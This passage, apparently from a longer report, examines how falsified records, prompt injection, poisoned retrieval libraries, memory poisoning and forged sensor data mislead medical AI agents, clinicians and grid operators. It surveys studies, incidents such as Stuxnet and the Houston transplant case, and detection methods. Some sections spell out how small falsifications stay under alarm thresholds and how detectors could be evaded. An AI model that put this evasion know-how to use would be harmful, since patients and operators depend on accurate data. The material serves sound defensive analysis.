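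A smaller change than halving the value would also work. Lowering the creatinine by 0.3 mg/dL, to 2.1, gives a clearance of 30.1, just above the threshold, and a sick patient's creatinine can easily change by that much from one day to the next. As with the export requests on the solar feeder, decisions close to a limit are the easiest to change.

An ordinary dosing alert system would calculate 53 and issue no warning. An AI agent could recommend the standard dose, show its arithmetic and cite the label correctly. Tests for reasoning errors would find none in either system.

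### False statements in patient notes

Notes and letters give an attacker more options than a numeric field, because they can contain a diagnosis, a recommendation or a specialist's supposed opinion. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that for tools that retrieve documents or act as agents, instructions hidden in such text are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data.

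Language models tend to accept false details in clinical text. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) planted made-up details, such as a nonexistent laboratory test, in simulated cases. Six models given 300 of these cases returned false information 50% to 82% of the time, according to EMARKETER's *Most GenAI chatbots are vulnerable to hallucinations*. Warning the models that some details might be inaccurate cut the average rate from 66% to 44%.

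The source of a false claim also seems to matter. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by the Mount Sinai health system in New York. The models accepted almost 47% of fabricated recommendations in real discharge notes but only 9% of false claims from the social media site Reddit. The claims differed, so part of the gap may exist because the models' training data included rebuttals of the Reddit myths. Still, an attacker who can write to a patient's record can put false claims in the format that the models accepted more often.

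In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested whether planted text could lead models to recommend dangerous treatment. They ran 12 simulated consultations three times on each of three small commercial models, with and without an attack. The planted text either contained an argument tailored to the patient or cited invented studies and guidelines. The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 attacked consultations (94.4%) and 4 of 108 normal ones.

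Three larger models did little better in a follow-up test. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. These were leading models in 2025, and newer ones may be more resistant. The attack altered the patient's messages on their way to the model, not the medical record, so it required control of the software that carried them. The paper's breakdown by severity is unreliable because it lists 36 trials in the most dangerous group, although five scenarios with nine runs each would make 45.

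### Why a team of AI agents can make the same mistake

Some medical systems have several agents discuss a case, in the hope that one will catch another's error. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) added one misleading passage to each of 591 medical exam cases and gave the cases to single models and to two such systems, MDAgents and MedAgents. They used eight kinds of passage, two that gave the model instructions and six that used persuasion. They counted an attack as successful if it changed a correct answer to the wrong one the attacker had chosen.

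| System and underlying model | No defence | Best existing defence (PromptArmor) | Judgements checked against findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, Qwen | 28.7% | 14.3% | 4.1% |
| MDAgents, Qwen | 26.8% | 15.0% | 3.7% |
| MedAgents, Qwen | 21.7% | 9.9% | 4.2% |
| Single model, Llama | 52.2% | 17.7% | 5.6% |
| MDAgents, Llama | 60.9% | 23.9% | 7.4% |

Discussion among the agents helped little, and with Llama it made the results worse. Every agent read the same altered record, so the team could not rely on a majority to outvote one mistaken agent. The attack raised the share of cases in which most agents in a Llama team agreed on a wrong answer from about a fifth to almost two-thirds.

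When models that had followed the planted text were asked to check it against the patient's findings, they rejected it in 84% to 89% of cases. The last column shows a defence based on this result. It separates findings, such as symptoms and test results, from judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations. It then removes any judgement that the findings don't support and asks the system to decide again. On unaltered cases, accuracy with the defence stayed within 0.4 percentage points of accuracy without it.

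The defence was weaker when systems wrote free-text recommendations from poisoned documents, reducing harmful answers from 26.5–33.3% to 12.4–19.9%. The defence also would not help the man with the blood clot. Because a creatinine result is a finding, the defence would accept the false value of 1.2 as evidence and could even delete a doctor's correct note that his kidneys were failing.

### Limiting an agent's access does not protect its conclusions

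Security teams often respond to such attacks by restricting what an agent can access. Kearns (2026) tested this defense in *Why Trust Your Agent?* on an agent that writes medical reports, using invented patients and five small commercial models. The original design gave one agent every tool. The redesign split the work among several agents, gave each only the data and tools it needed, and screened requests for suspicious text.

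Attacks aimed at stealing data, misusing tools or replacing the report with other text succeeded in 21.7% of trials against the original design and 2.5% against the redesign. But attacks that used false text in the patient's record to change the reported COVID-19 diagnosis succeeded in 23 of 30 trials before the redesign and 22 of 30 after it. Thirty trials are too few for a precise rate, but there is no sign that the redesign helped. The agent has to read the record to write the report, so taking away its other privileges does not stop this attack.

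Newer models with more time to reason can be harder to mislead. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 difficult published cases. Some prompts included the reasoning of a simulated clinician who had missed the diagnosis. Including this reasoning lowered the share of answers that contained the correct diagnosis by 5.4 percentage points on average. The share fell by 29.8 points for the older GPT-4o but barely fell for Gemini 3 Pro.

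The models also repeated some of the simulated clinician's harmful suggestions, including an average of 32.1% of those that could have caused death. Lopez and colleagues then ran each case 20 times and kept only suggestions that appeared in more than half the runs, which cut the figure to 5.3%. This method removes mistakes that a model makes only occasionally, but it would not correct an error caused by a false creatinine value, which leads to the same wrong dose every time.

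A hospital could hide earlier doctors' opinions from its models, but that would remove useful information. When the simulated clinician's list included the correct diagnosis, the models listed it 20.4 percentage points more often than when they worked alone. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that part of this gain came from copying.

### Poisoned libraries of medical images

Some systems help a model interpret an X-ray or tissue sample by finding a similar image in a library and adding that image's report to the model's context. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines how an attacker could poison such a library without knowing which patients' images doctors would submit.

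Chest X-rays look broadly alike, so one typical image can be a close match for many patients. The researchers made small changes to 40 images, less than 1% of the library, so that the search software treated them as typical. They also made medically plausible changes to the attached reports. For example, a "massive" finding became "moderate", or a recommendation for an immediate CT scan became one for a follow-up in six months. Blatant errors work less well because the model often detects and corrects them.

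On average, the attack reduced performance by 8.78% compared with a clean library. These are the results for GPT-5 with one of the search models, on a scale where 0 means guessing and 100 means every answer was correct:

| Task | No library | Clean library (average of search models) | Poisoned library | Poisoned library, only cases where the search returned a poisoned entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
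| Yes/no questions, chest X-rays (IU-XRay) | 88.3 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 87.4 |
| Yes/no questions, chest X-rays (MIMIC) | 61.3 | 73.2 | 63.5 | 50.0 |
| Classifying tissue samples (MHIST) | 31.4 | 69.2 | 48.9 | 30.0 |
| Classifying tissue samples (PCam) | 13.1 | 37.2 | 27.5 | 1.0 |

In all four tasks, GPT-5 did better on average with the poisoned library than with none, so a hospital that compared the two averages would conclude that the library was helping. But when the search returned a poisoned entry, GPT-5 did worse than it would have with no library. The average hides those cases, much as it does for a model with poisoned training data.

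Three filters for unusual images, unusual reports or mismatched pairs hardly reduced how often the search returned poisoned entries. The experiment favoured the attacker in one respect, because the model received only the closest match and so had no genuine report from the library that could contradict the false one. The attacker must also be able to add entries to the library and obtain a sample of its contents. Yang and colleagues tested only flat images, not three-dimensional scans.

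### Tumours added to and removed from scans

An attacker can also alter the patient's own images. In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky and colleagues trained a neural network to add lung tumours to CT scans or erase real ones. Three radiologists unaware of the tampering diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with added tumours and judged 94% of the patients with erased tumours to be healthy. Even after learning of the attack, the radiologists accepted 60% of the fake tumours in a second set of scans and missed 87% of the removals. The attack also fooled an automated lung cancer screening program every time.

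With a hospital's permission, the researchers covertly intercepted and altered scans on its working network. The radiologists' results come from only three people, but the network test showed that DICOM's optional encryption offers no protection if a hospital leaves it off.

An attacker can more easily mislead a model that reads both images and text, by hiding an instruction in the image and leaving the anatomy unchanged. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* examines instructions hidden in images, file metadata or invisible characters. According to Goh and colleagues' summary of the experiments, such instructions significantly reduced the models' accuracy in detecting malignant lesions. A radiologist who looked at the same image would still see the lesion, but could not see one that an attacker had erased from the scan.

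Documents are just as hard to judge by eye. In *The Mirage of LLM Guardrails* (2026), participants who knew that some doctors' notes might be fake flagged only 125 of the 348 notes altered with AI (35.9%). They also flagged so many genuine notes that their overall accuracy was 46.1%, about what random guessing would achieve.

### How often clinicians accept wrong advice

Goh and colleagues treat a clinician's approval as the final and most important safeguard before software changes a record or makes a referral. Clinicians catch errors, but in controlled studies, wrong advice has also misled them. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it.

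The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI tool. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
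|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists rejected bad suggestions more often, but still rated fewer than half of the mammograms with bad suggestions correctly. The study doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because the tool was simulated and wrong much more often than a hospital would probably tolerate. Radiologists who saw that many errors at work might soon stop trusting the tool.

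Wrong advice can still mislead physicians trained in AI. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, all graduates of a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Those who received answers with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct answers.

Clinicians can also do worse with wrong advice than with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which this happened, and in which correct advice made a correct decision about ten times as likely. It also reports that people defer to software more when its output is hard to verify, and that an explanation from the software sometimes increases their trust in a wrong answer. An agent that shows a correct dose calculation based on a false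 creatinine value might have that effect.

The best counter-evidence comes from a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical AI system, in heart care. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. They identified most of them, and made fewer errors overall when working with AMIE. In one example, AMIE described an abnormality that the patient's heart scan report did not mention, an error a cardiologist could catch by reading the report.

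In all these studies, the advice was wrong but the case data were sound. The readers had the evidence they needed to reject the advice, though they often failed to use that evidence. An altered record removes some of it, so clinicians would probably catch fewer errors than in these experiments.

A doctor on a ward, however, has information that written cases leave out. The man with the blood clot might mention his kidney disease, or a nurse might notice that he is passing little urine. His urea, another waste product that usually rises when the kidneys fail, might still be high. A pharmacist who treated him last month might remember the lower dose. Hospitals also often repeat creatinine tests in sick patients, so a true result the next morning could limit the harm to one or two excess doses.

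None of the studies above measured how often such clues expose a false result. A second blood sample that passes through the same corrupted translation rule will also come back wrong. Repeat tests also come too late for decisions a doctor can't reverse, such as an operation.

### Why the harm can look like ordinary illness

Creatinine often falls from 2.4 to 1.2 when a dehydrated patient receives fluids, so a false result of 1.2 can look like recovery. If the next true result is 2.4 again, the doctor may conclude that the kidneys worsened overnight and look for a medical cause.

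The bleeding could also have happened without tampering, because blood thinners cause some bleeding even at the right dose. Suppose a ward treats 50 patients like this one each year, and serious bleeding affects 2% on the correct dose and 4% on the doubled dose. The ward would expect one case a year with sound data and two if someone had altered every patient's result. Even with sound data, it would see two or more cases in about one year in four, so the extra case would hardly stand out.

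Ordinary mistakes can cause an overdose too. If a nurse enters the man's weight in pounds in a field meant for kilograms, the record shows 154 instead of 70. Even with his true creatinine of 2.4, the formula then gives a clearance of 58 mL/min, so the software recommends the standard dose for a 154-kilogram man, 154 mg every 12 hours. That is 308 mg a day, more than four times the 70 mg he should get.

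AI tools that write notes add another source of innocent errors. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tested what happens when AI-written text in a record suggests a diagnosis that the record may not support. In a sample of 24 pairs of summaries, a clinician found ten pairs in which a second model had carried the suggestion forward, each time as a possible diagnosis. The researchers chose the sample to check their scoring method, so ten in 24 isn't an estimate of how often this happens. A planted diagnosis could spread through the record in the same way, and a later reader might mistake it for an error by the note-writing software.

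If the man bleeds, a doctor who reviews his care will find a recorded creatinine of 1.2 and a dose that matches it. Unless the doctor has reason to doubt the result, they will probably conclude that the bleeding was a known side effect of a correctly prescribed drug.

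## Has such tampering happened outside the laboratory?

Attackers have falsified what industrial operators see on their screens, and companies have tried to plant memories in AI assistants that the public uses. No public account of these incidents documents poisoned or manipulated data changing a decision by an AI agent in a power grid or hospital.

The known cases fall into four classes. In the first, people fed false data to operators, controllers or other decision systems. In the second, people tried to manipulate AI systems in everyday use. In the third, intruders gained access that would have let them falsify data, but used it to break equipment. The fourth consists of findings and demonstrations by researchers. Mirsky and colleagues, for example, altered scans on a hospital network with permission.

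| Case | Class | Known effect | AI involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered in 2010 | False data | Probably broken centrifuges, number unknown | No |
| Controllers in US facilities, 2026 | False data | Disruption and financial loss at a few sites | No |
| Transplant records, Houston, 2023–2024 | False data, by an insider | Patients allegedly missed organ offers | No |
| Promotional memories, reported in 2026 | Manipulation of deployed AI | Attempts counted, successes unknown | Yes |
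| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | Access without known falsification | Lost communication, one turbine stopped | No |
| Flaws in solar equipment, 2025 | Research finding | None; vendors fixed the flaws | No |

### Stuxnet and the 21-second recording

Stuxnet was malware written to damage the gas centrifuges that enrich uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) identified two attacks in its code. The earlier one placed itself inside the industrial controllers, between the sensors and the plant's control program. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and replayed them in a loop, so the control program, the operators' screens and any alarm software received normal readings. Meanwhile, it closed valves to raise the gas pressure. The control program kept running, but its commands no longer reached the valves.

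Langner believes, with less certainty, that the malware also changed the calibration of separate pressure controllers, which would then have treated any pressure as normal and kept the relief valves shut.

Langner found that Stuxnet replayed recorded readings only in its pressure attack on the centrifuges, although many accounts say it did so while changing their speed. The speed attack, which followed in 2009, suspended the control program, so a display of rotor speed would have kept showing the last value from before the attack, much like the frozen tie-line measurements in Germany in 2019.

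Stuxnet was discovered because of a malfunctioning computer, not because of its false readings. In 2007, someone submitted a sample of the early version to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, but no antivirus company understood what it was. The later version spread by itself and was much easier to spot. In June 2010, an antivirus researcher in Belarus received a report that a customer's computer in Iran kept restarting (Zetter, 2011). Langner thinks the early version might never have come to light without the later one.

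How much damage Stuxnet did is still uncertain. Nobody has published how many controllers it infected, and Langner concedes that the centrifuge problems of 2009 could have had another cause. Iran's centrifuges often broke without any attack. *Did Stuxnet take out 1000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, cites officials who put routine failures at up to 10% a year. At that rate, a linked group of 164 centrifuges would lose up to about 16 a year, so a few more failures would look routine. The pressure attack also monitored the centrifuges closely, which Langner takes as a sign that its makers wanted rotors to wear out early without causing a mass failure that engineers would investigate.

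An AI agent that took its data from the controllers Stuxnet infected would have received the same 21 seconds of replayed sensor data as the operators, although Stuxnet did not target an AI system.

### False displays at American facilities

The most recent evidence comes from the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a warning issued with six other US agencies in April and updated in July. Programmable logic controllers are small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. The attackers reached controllers left exposed to the internet, copied the program files, and altered or deleted parts of them. They also manipulated the data on operators' displays.

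The changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning operators. At one site, the altered program still did its normal work but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. The targets included energy, water and government facilities.

This is good evidence that attackers falsify data in working plants, but weaker evidence of subtle deception, because the agencies do not say which values the attackers changed, whether the false values looked normal, or whether an operator acted on them. Obviously wrong values on a screen would also count as manipulated data, and staff would notice them at once.

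### Altered transplant records in Houston

The clearest clinical case involves a doctor with legitimate access to the records. Federal prosecutors accuse a former director of liver transplantation at Memorial Hermann, a Houston hospital system, of making false statements in five patients' records. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Houston transplant doctor indicted for making false statements in patients’ medical records*, the entries made the patients ineligible for organ offers while they were on the national waiting list, and neither the patients nor other members of their care team knew.

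CBS News' *Renowned Houston surgeon allegedly faked records to block patients' liver transplants* gives more detail from the indictment, which covers March 2023 to March 2024. One patient was ineligible for about 149 days and another for about 69. Three of the five patients died, and two received livers at other hospitals. The surgeon's lawyer says that everything the surgeon did was lawful and in good faith. Parker, Saavedra and Martinez (2026) reported in *Former Memorial Hermann transplant physician accused of falsifying patient records* that the case was still before a federal court in August 2026.

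A federal inspection also supports the indictment's claim that someone changed the records. *New details emerge in Memorial Hermann transplant probe* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that inspectors reviewed 14 patients and found improper changes to 12 of their records in the national transplant database. The changes often restricted which donors a patient could accept. If an entry rules out nearly every donor, the patient gets no offers even though the matching software works correctly.

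Becker's Hospital Review's *Former Memorial Hermann transplant leader charged with falsifying records* reports that, according to the inspection documents, the surgeon admitted taking "shortcuts" by altering records in that database to make sure patients were safely transplanted. The evidence that clinical data was altered is solid, but the effect on care remains an allegation. It is also unclear whether any of the changes caused a death. One of the three patients died during an operation to receive a new liver.

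### Companies that plant memories in assistants

The promotional memories that Microsoft observed are the only case in the table that involves a deployed AI system. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found about 50 different prompts from 31 companies in links sent by email. The links typically came from "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites. Clicking one opened an assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. One health service wanted assistants to remember it as a source for citations.

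All the companies were legitimate businesses. Ready-made tools make it easy for website owners to add such buttons, and companies use the technique openly enough that a security team found dozens of examples in two months.

Microsoft counted only attempts, however, and doesn't report how many assistants saved the memory or how many users later received a different answer. It says that success varied between products and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its examples of serious harm, such as a small business ruined by biased investment advice, are hypothetical. Microsoft also sells security software that can search for these links.

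David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that memory poisoning has so far been used mainly by security researchers rather than attackers. He adds that attackers might be using it more than he can see, because it may leave no malware or stolen password for ordinary security tools to find.

### Poland, where the attackers broke the equipment

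On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national team that investigates such attacks, they got into the substations that connect the farms to the grid, loaded corrupted software onto some controllers and deleted the files on others. The farms kept generating, but the grid's operators could no longer communicate with them or control them remotely.

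The damaged controllers normally report a substation's condition to the grid operator. An attacker who can replace a controller's software might be able to make it report false values, although this would take much more skill than breaking it. CERT Polska describes no falsified readings, so the attack belongs with the intrusions in which attackers gained access but are not known to have falsified data.

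At the large heating plant, intruders had explored the network as early as March 2025 and looked at computers with "scada" in their names, a common term for industrial control software. CERT Polska could not confirm that the same people carried out the December attack. The December attackers tried to erase the plant's data, but security software stopped them.

A smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people, was attacked the same morning. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that the attackers stopped several controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Maintenance was under way, so staff assumed a contractor's engineers had made a mistake and reported the event for information only. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the other attacks, and it needed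 more than three months to reconstruct what had happened.

If the smaller plant had been the only target, the shutdown might have been attributed to a contractor's error. Everyone could also see that the turbine had stopped, whereas a wrong reading that led to a slightly worse decision would have given the staff much less reason to call anyone.

### Solar flaws and a forecast of blackouts

In 2025, the security company Forescout disclosed 46 vulnerabilities in solar power products from Sungrow, Growatt and SMA. It found them in its own research, which covered six of the world's ten largest makers of solar power systems, and did not report that anyone had exploited them. The three makers have since fixed the flaws.

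Forescout warned that an attacker could have used such flaws to take over fleets of inverters, the devices that convert a solar panel's output for the grid. According to earlier research it cites, an attacker who controlled 4.5 gigawatts could push Europe's grid frequency down to 49 hertz, the point at which operators must cut off some customers. Europe has about 270 gigawatts of solar capacity, so Forescout concludes that controlling less than 2% of inverters would be enough.

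That calculation holds only when the panels are producing at full capacity. At 30% of capacity, the attacker would need 5.6% of them, and at night switching them off would have no effect. The attacker would also have to control all of those panels at the same moment, before the makers or grid operators responded. Forescout says the effect depends on how much emergency generation is available and how quickly it can start. Forescout also sells software that finds vulnerable solar devices.

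CERT Polska estimated, based on the conditions of a particular day, that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid. This estimate and the more dramatic one can both be right, because 30 farms are a far smaller target than 4.5 gigawatts of inverters. But the Polish estimate concerns equipment that attackers had actually broken into.

Forescout's review of 93 older security flaws in solar power systems may be more relevant to the threat of false data than its blackout scenario. Of those flaws, 38% were in monitoring devices, 25% in cloud services and 15% in inverters. Xia's simulated attack depended on controlling the telemetry that passes through such monitoring devices and cloud services.

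### Why are there so few known cases?

One explanation is that attackers have easier ways to get what they want. A false reading has to be plausible, and the attacker needs to know how the plant or hospital will react to it. Wiping a controller takes little more than a password. Another explanation is that such attacks happen but victims mistake them for faults, errors or illness. The two explanations predict different things:

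| What investigators can examine | If attackers have easier means | If attacks go unrecognised |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions by people who could have falsified data | Most of them wiped, locked or stopped equipment | Some falsified data, and investigators find out late |
| How known cases of false data came to light | Usually because someone noticed the false data | Often by luck or through an unrelated fault |
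| Random checks of old records against independent evidence | Very little deliberate tampering | Cases that nobody had suspected |

The Polish attacks fit the first explanation well. The attackers had deep access to energy sites, but they chose to destroy things and wanted results on a winter morning. Even Stuxnet's makers moved from the elaborate pressure attack to a simpler one without the replay. Langner describes the pressure attack as so finely tuned that a small change in the plant's configuration could have made it useless.

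The way Stuxnet was discovered fits the second explanation, as does the first diagnosis at the smaller Polish plant. In Houston, the alleged changes continued for about a year. Leo Simonovich, head of industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, claims more broadly in POWER that infrastructure operators take months to discover and recover from attacks. He gives no data for this, and he works for a supplier.

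A handful of cases cannot settle the question, partly because they exclude attacks that nobody recognised. Anyone can also explain a lack of known cases by saying that the attacks are well hidden. Random checks would be a fairer test because their results could support or weaken that explanation. The Houston inspection found changes in 12 of 14 records, but it followed earlier suspicions, so it does not show how common altered records are elsewhere.

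Easier methods probably explain most of the lack of known cases among attackers who want immediate, visible damage. They explain much less about attackers who want to cause slow harm without ever being suspected, because breaking a controller would draw attention. There has also been little to attack, because few of the AI agents known to be in use make decisions about power or treatment by themselves. If that is the main reason, cases should start to appear as agents gain the authority to dispatch power or place orders, even if attackers become no more skilled.

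## Which monitoring can tell tampered data from normal data?

A creatinine result of 1.2 looks the same whether an analyser measured it or an attacker entered it. To detect tampering, monitoring software has to compare the value with something else: earlier values, a physical law, another source or another model's output. An attacker who knows which comparison the software makes can try to create false data that passes it.

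### A reading against its own past

The simplest test raises an alarm when a single reading is far from its usual value, often more than three standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). An attacker can avoid the alarm by making a smaller change and keeping it in place. The cumulative-sum test adds up small deviations until a lasting one stands out. For increases, it calculates

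$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

- $x_t$ is how far the latest reading lies above its normal average, in standard deviations.
- $k$ is the allowance, which keeps ordinary variation from building up.
- $S_t$ is the running total. The alarm sounds when it exceeds a threshold $h$.

A second total does the same for decreases. With the common settings $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, a reading that stays one standard deviation too high adds 0.5 each time on average, so the total reaches 5 after about ten readings. Published tables give these averages:

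| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Readings until an alarm, cumulative sum | Readings until an alarm, three-standard-deviation limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 | 370 |
| 0.25 | 139 | 281 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 155 |
| 1 | 10 | 44 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |

The test has to be applied to a quantity that stays abnormal during the tampering. In the earlier example, someone falsified a tie-line reading to be 100 megawatts (MW) too high. The controller soon brought the displayed export back to 300 MW, so a cumulative sum of that reading would show nothing lasting, but the grid's frequency stayed 0.005 hertz too low. If frequency normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.02 hertz, that is a shift of 0.25 standard deviations. With one reading a minute, the test would detect it in about 2 hours and 20 minutes on average, while the clock error that prompts a correction took 33 hours to build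 up.

The same test would also give a false alarm about every eight hours. The actual rate would probably be higher, because the table assumes that successive readings are independent, and frequency readings a minute apart are not. Operators would see only that frequency had been slightly low for some time, not whose meter was wrong. The test would give about 46 false alarms a day on a single signal read every four seconds.

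Software that keeps recalculating the normal average from recent data can miss slow tampering. If an attacker raises a reading slightly each day, the false values become part of the next day's normal range. A fixed average avoids this, but ordinary seasonal changes will set off the alarm. Stuxnet's 21-second recording of normal operation would also have passed a test of averages. A search for exact repeats would have found it, because genuine sensor noise almost never repeats exactly.

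### A patient's result against the previous one

Laboratories use a similar comparison called a delta check, mainly to catch mixed-up samples. The software holds a new result if it differs too much from the patient's last one. Suppose the limit for creatinine is a change of 40% within three days. If the man with the blood clot had a true result of 2.4 yesterday and a false one of 1.2 today, the 50% fall would exceed the limit. A technologist would see both values, check the label on the tube and perhaps rerun the sample, which would give 2.4.

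A false value of 2.1 would pass because it is only 12.5% lower, but it would still raise his estimated kidney function above the threshold for the full dose. The check also can't work if he has just arrived and has no earlier result to compare. If his first recorded result was the false 1.2, the true 2.4 would set off the alarm the next day. The technologist would confirm the 2.4 and might not think to question the earlier result.

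A delta check in the laboratory's own system cannot catch a value that someone alters later, in the interface software or the patient record. To catch such changes, the hospital would have to repeat the check where the agent reads the data.

Some laboratories also track a running average of all patients' results, which can reveal a badly calibrated analyser. This average would probably expose a corrupted translation rule that halved every creatinine result, but one patient's altered result among hundreds would hardly change it.

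### Measurements with too little noise

Monitoring can make a stronger comparison in the power grid because measurements can be checked against physical laws. The standard bad-data test raises an alarm when measurements differ too much from the state estimate. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) found in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* that some forged measurements match the estimate more closely than real measurements do.

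These attacks use a neural network that learns from past telemetry to produce a complete set of plausible measurements. Its training penalises squared errors, which are smallest when the network outputs the average of anything it can't predict. It therefore learns how flows and voltages vary together but leaves out much of the meters' random noise. Changes in demand hide the missing noise in the raw measurements, but state estimation removes those changes and leaves unusually small residuals.

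The detector needs no examples of attacks. It takes $J$, the statistic from the standard test, and raises an alarm if the value falls in either the highest or the lowest 2.5% of its normal range. The results for three kinds of attack on two simulated grids were:

| | 14 buses | 118 buses |
|---|---|---|
| Median $J$, genuine measurements | 40.2 | 354.7 |
| Median $J$, forged measurements | 1.9 to 10.0 | 8.0 to 16.0 |
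| Attacks caught by the standard test | 1% to 5% | 2% to 5% |
| Attacks caught by the two-sided test | 89% to 93% | 99% |
| False alarms, two-sided test | 4.0% | 4.1% |

A control room that runs state estimation every five minutes would get about 12 false alarms a day at this rate. Because $J$ is one number for the whole grid, an alarm would not identify a particular meter. Operators would also need training to take an alarm seriously, because the measurements that triggered it would fit together unusually well.

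The detection rates are for meter noise that follows the normal distribution. When Liu, Wu and Liu tried other kinds of noise with one attack on the smaller grid, the detector caught 70% to 88%, with false alarms between 4.3% and 6.4%. They did not test attackers who know about the detector and put realistic noise back. The test would not catch the classic 2009 attack, which adds a consistent false pattern to genuine measurements and so leaves their noise in place.

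Detectors that learn from examples can fail in the opposite way. In the same experiments, a neural network trained to recognise the 2009 attack caught it almost perfectly but caught none of the newer attacks.

### Small attacks hidden in the noise

Li and colleagues, who studied attacks about as small as ordinary noise, also propose a way to detect them. Their method uses relations between measurements that hold no matter how much power customers use. For example, if three identical lines connect substations 1, 2 and 3 in a triangle, the flow from 1 to 2 plus the flow from 2 to 3 always equals the flow from 1 to 3, as in 60 + 40 = 100 MW.

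The software learns such relations from past measurements, without the utility's network records, and raises an alarm when new measurements depart from them. Attackers who learn the relations from noisy data get them slightly wrong. Li and colleagues argue that attackers need a more precise estimate than the defender does, because some of the defender's errors cancel out. An attacker who knew the relations exactly could still falsify measurements in a way that preserves them, and so avoid the alarm.

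In simulations on grids of 14 to 118 buses, an attack moved the estimated state by more than 5% without visibly changing the residuals, but the detector's signal rose clearly during the attack. Detection worked until the noise reached about 0.01 per unit (1% of the grid's reference values), roughly the level the authors consider typical for the sensors they modelled. Above that, the detector could no longer reliably separate attacks from normal variation. Losing the data from about half the meters on the smallest grid cut the F1 score to just under 0.71. The paper gives no separate false-alarm rate, so a utility could not use it to estimate how many alarms to expect on a normal day.

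Opening one of the three lines, or changing its electrical properties, also breaks the old relation. Routine switching could therefore look like an attack until the software learned the new pattern.

### Changing the grid to expose a forged response

Operators can deliberately change such relations. Some power lines carry devices that adjust their reactance, which is part of their opposition to alternating current. Suppose an attacker adds 10 MW to the reported flows from 1 to 2 and from 1 to 3. The sum is still zero (70 − 110 + 40 = 0). The operator then secretly lowers the reactance of the line between 1 and 2 by 10%. The genuine flows adjust to a new relation, in which the flow from 1 to 2 is multiplied by 0.9. The attacker's additions no longer cancel, since 0.9 × 10 − 10 leaves a mismatch of −1 MW.

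Noise could easily hide a mismatch of 1 MW. A larger adjustment would make the mismatch more visible, but it could push power onto less efficient routes and would be easier for the attacker to notice.

A second method adds a secret signal to the grid. The operator tells a battery to vary its output by 1 MW up or down in a random pattern, then checks whether a nearby meter shows the same pattern. If the meter's noise has a standard deviation of 5 MW, the change is too small to see in one reading, so the software multiplies each reading's deviation by +1 or −1 to match the pattern and averages the results. The average should be close to 1 MW for a live meter and close to zero for a recording. After 225 readings, its standard error is 5/√225, or 0.33 MW, so a 1 MW response is three standard errors above zero. With a reading every four seconds, this takes 15 minutes.

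Checking meter readings for a pattern created by commands to a battery would expose a replayed recording like Stuxnet's. It would miss an attacker who added a constant 100 MW to live readings, because the pattern would still be there. An attacker who could read the commands could also add the expected pattern to forged readings. If the pattern is missing, staff have to check whether the battery followed its commands before they suspect the meter.

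### An agent's memories against their sources and one another

No physical law constrains the notes in an agent's memory. Software can check how a note is worded, where it came from and whether it contradicts other notes.

Wording is the weakest of these clues. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested memory software from Karunanidhi's own company. The software's filter caught 83% of instructions hidden in other content but accepted all 360 plainly worded false statements. These statements made up only 1.2% of the memory, yet they cut the agent's share of correct answers from 85% to 30%. Karunanidhi does not expect better filters of this kind to help.

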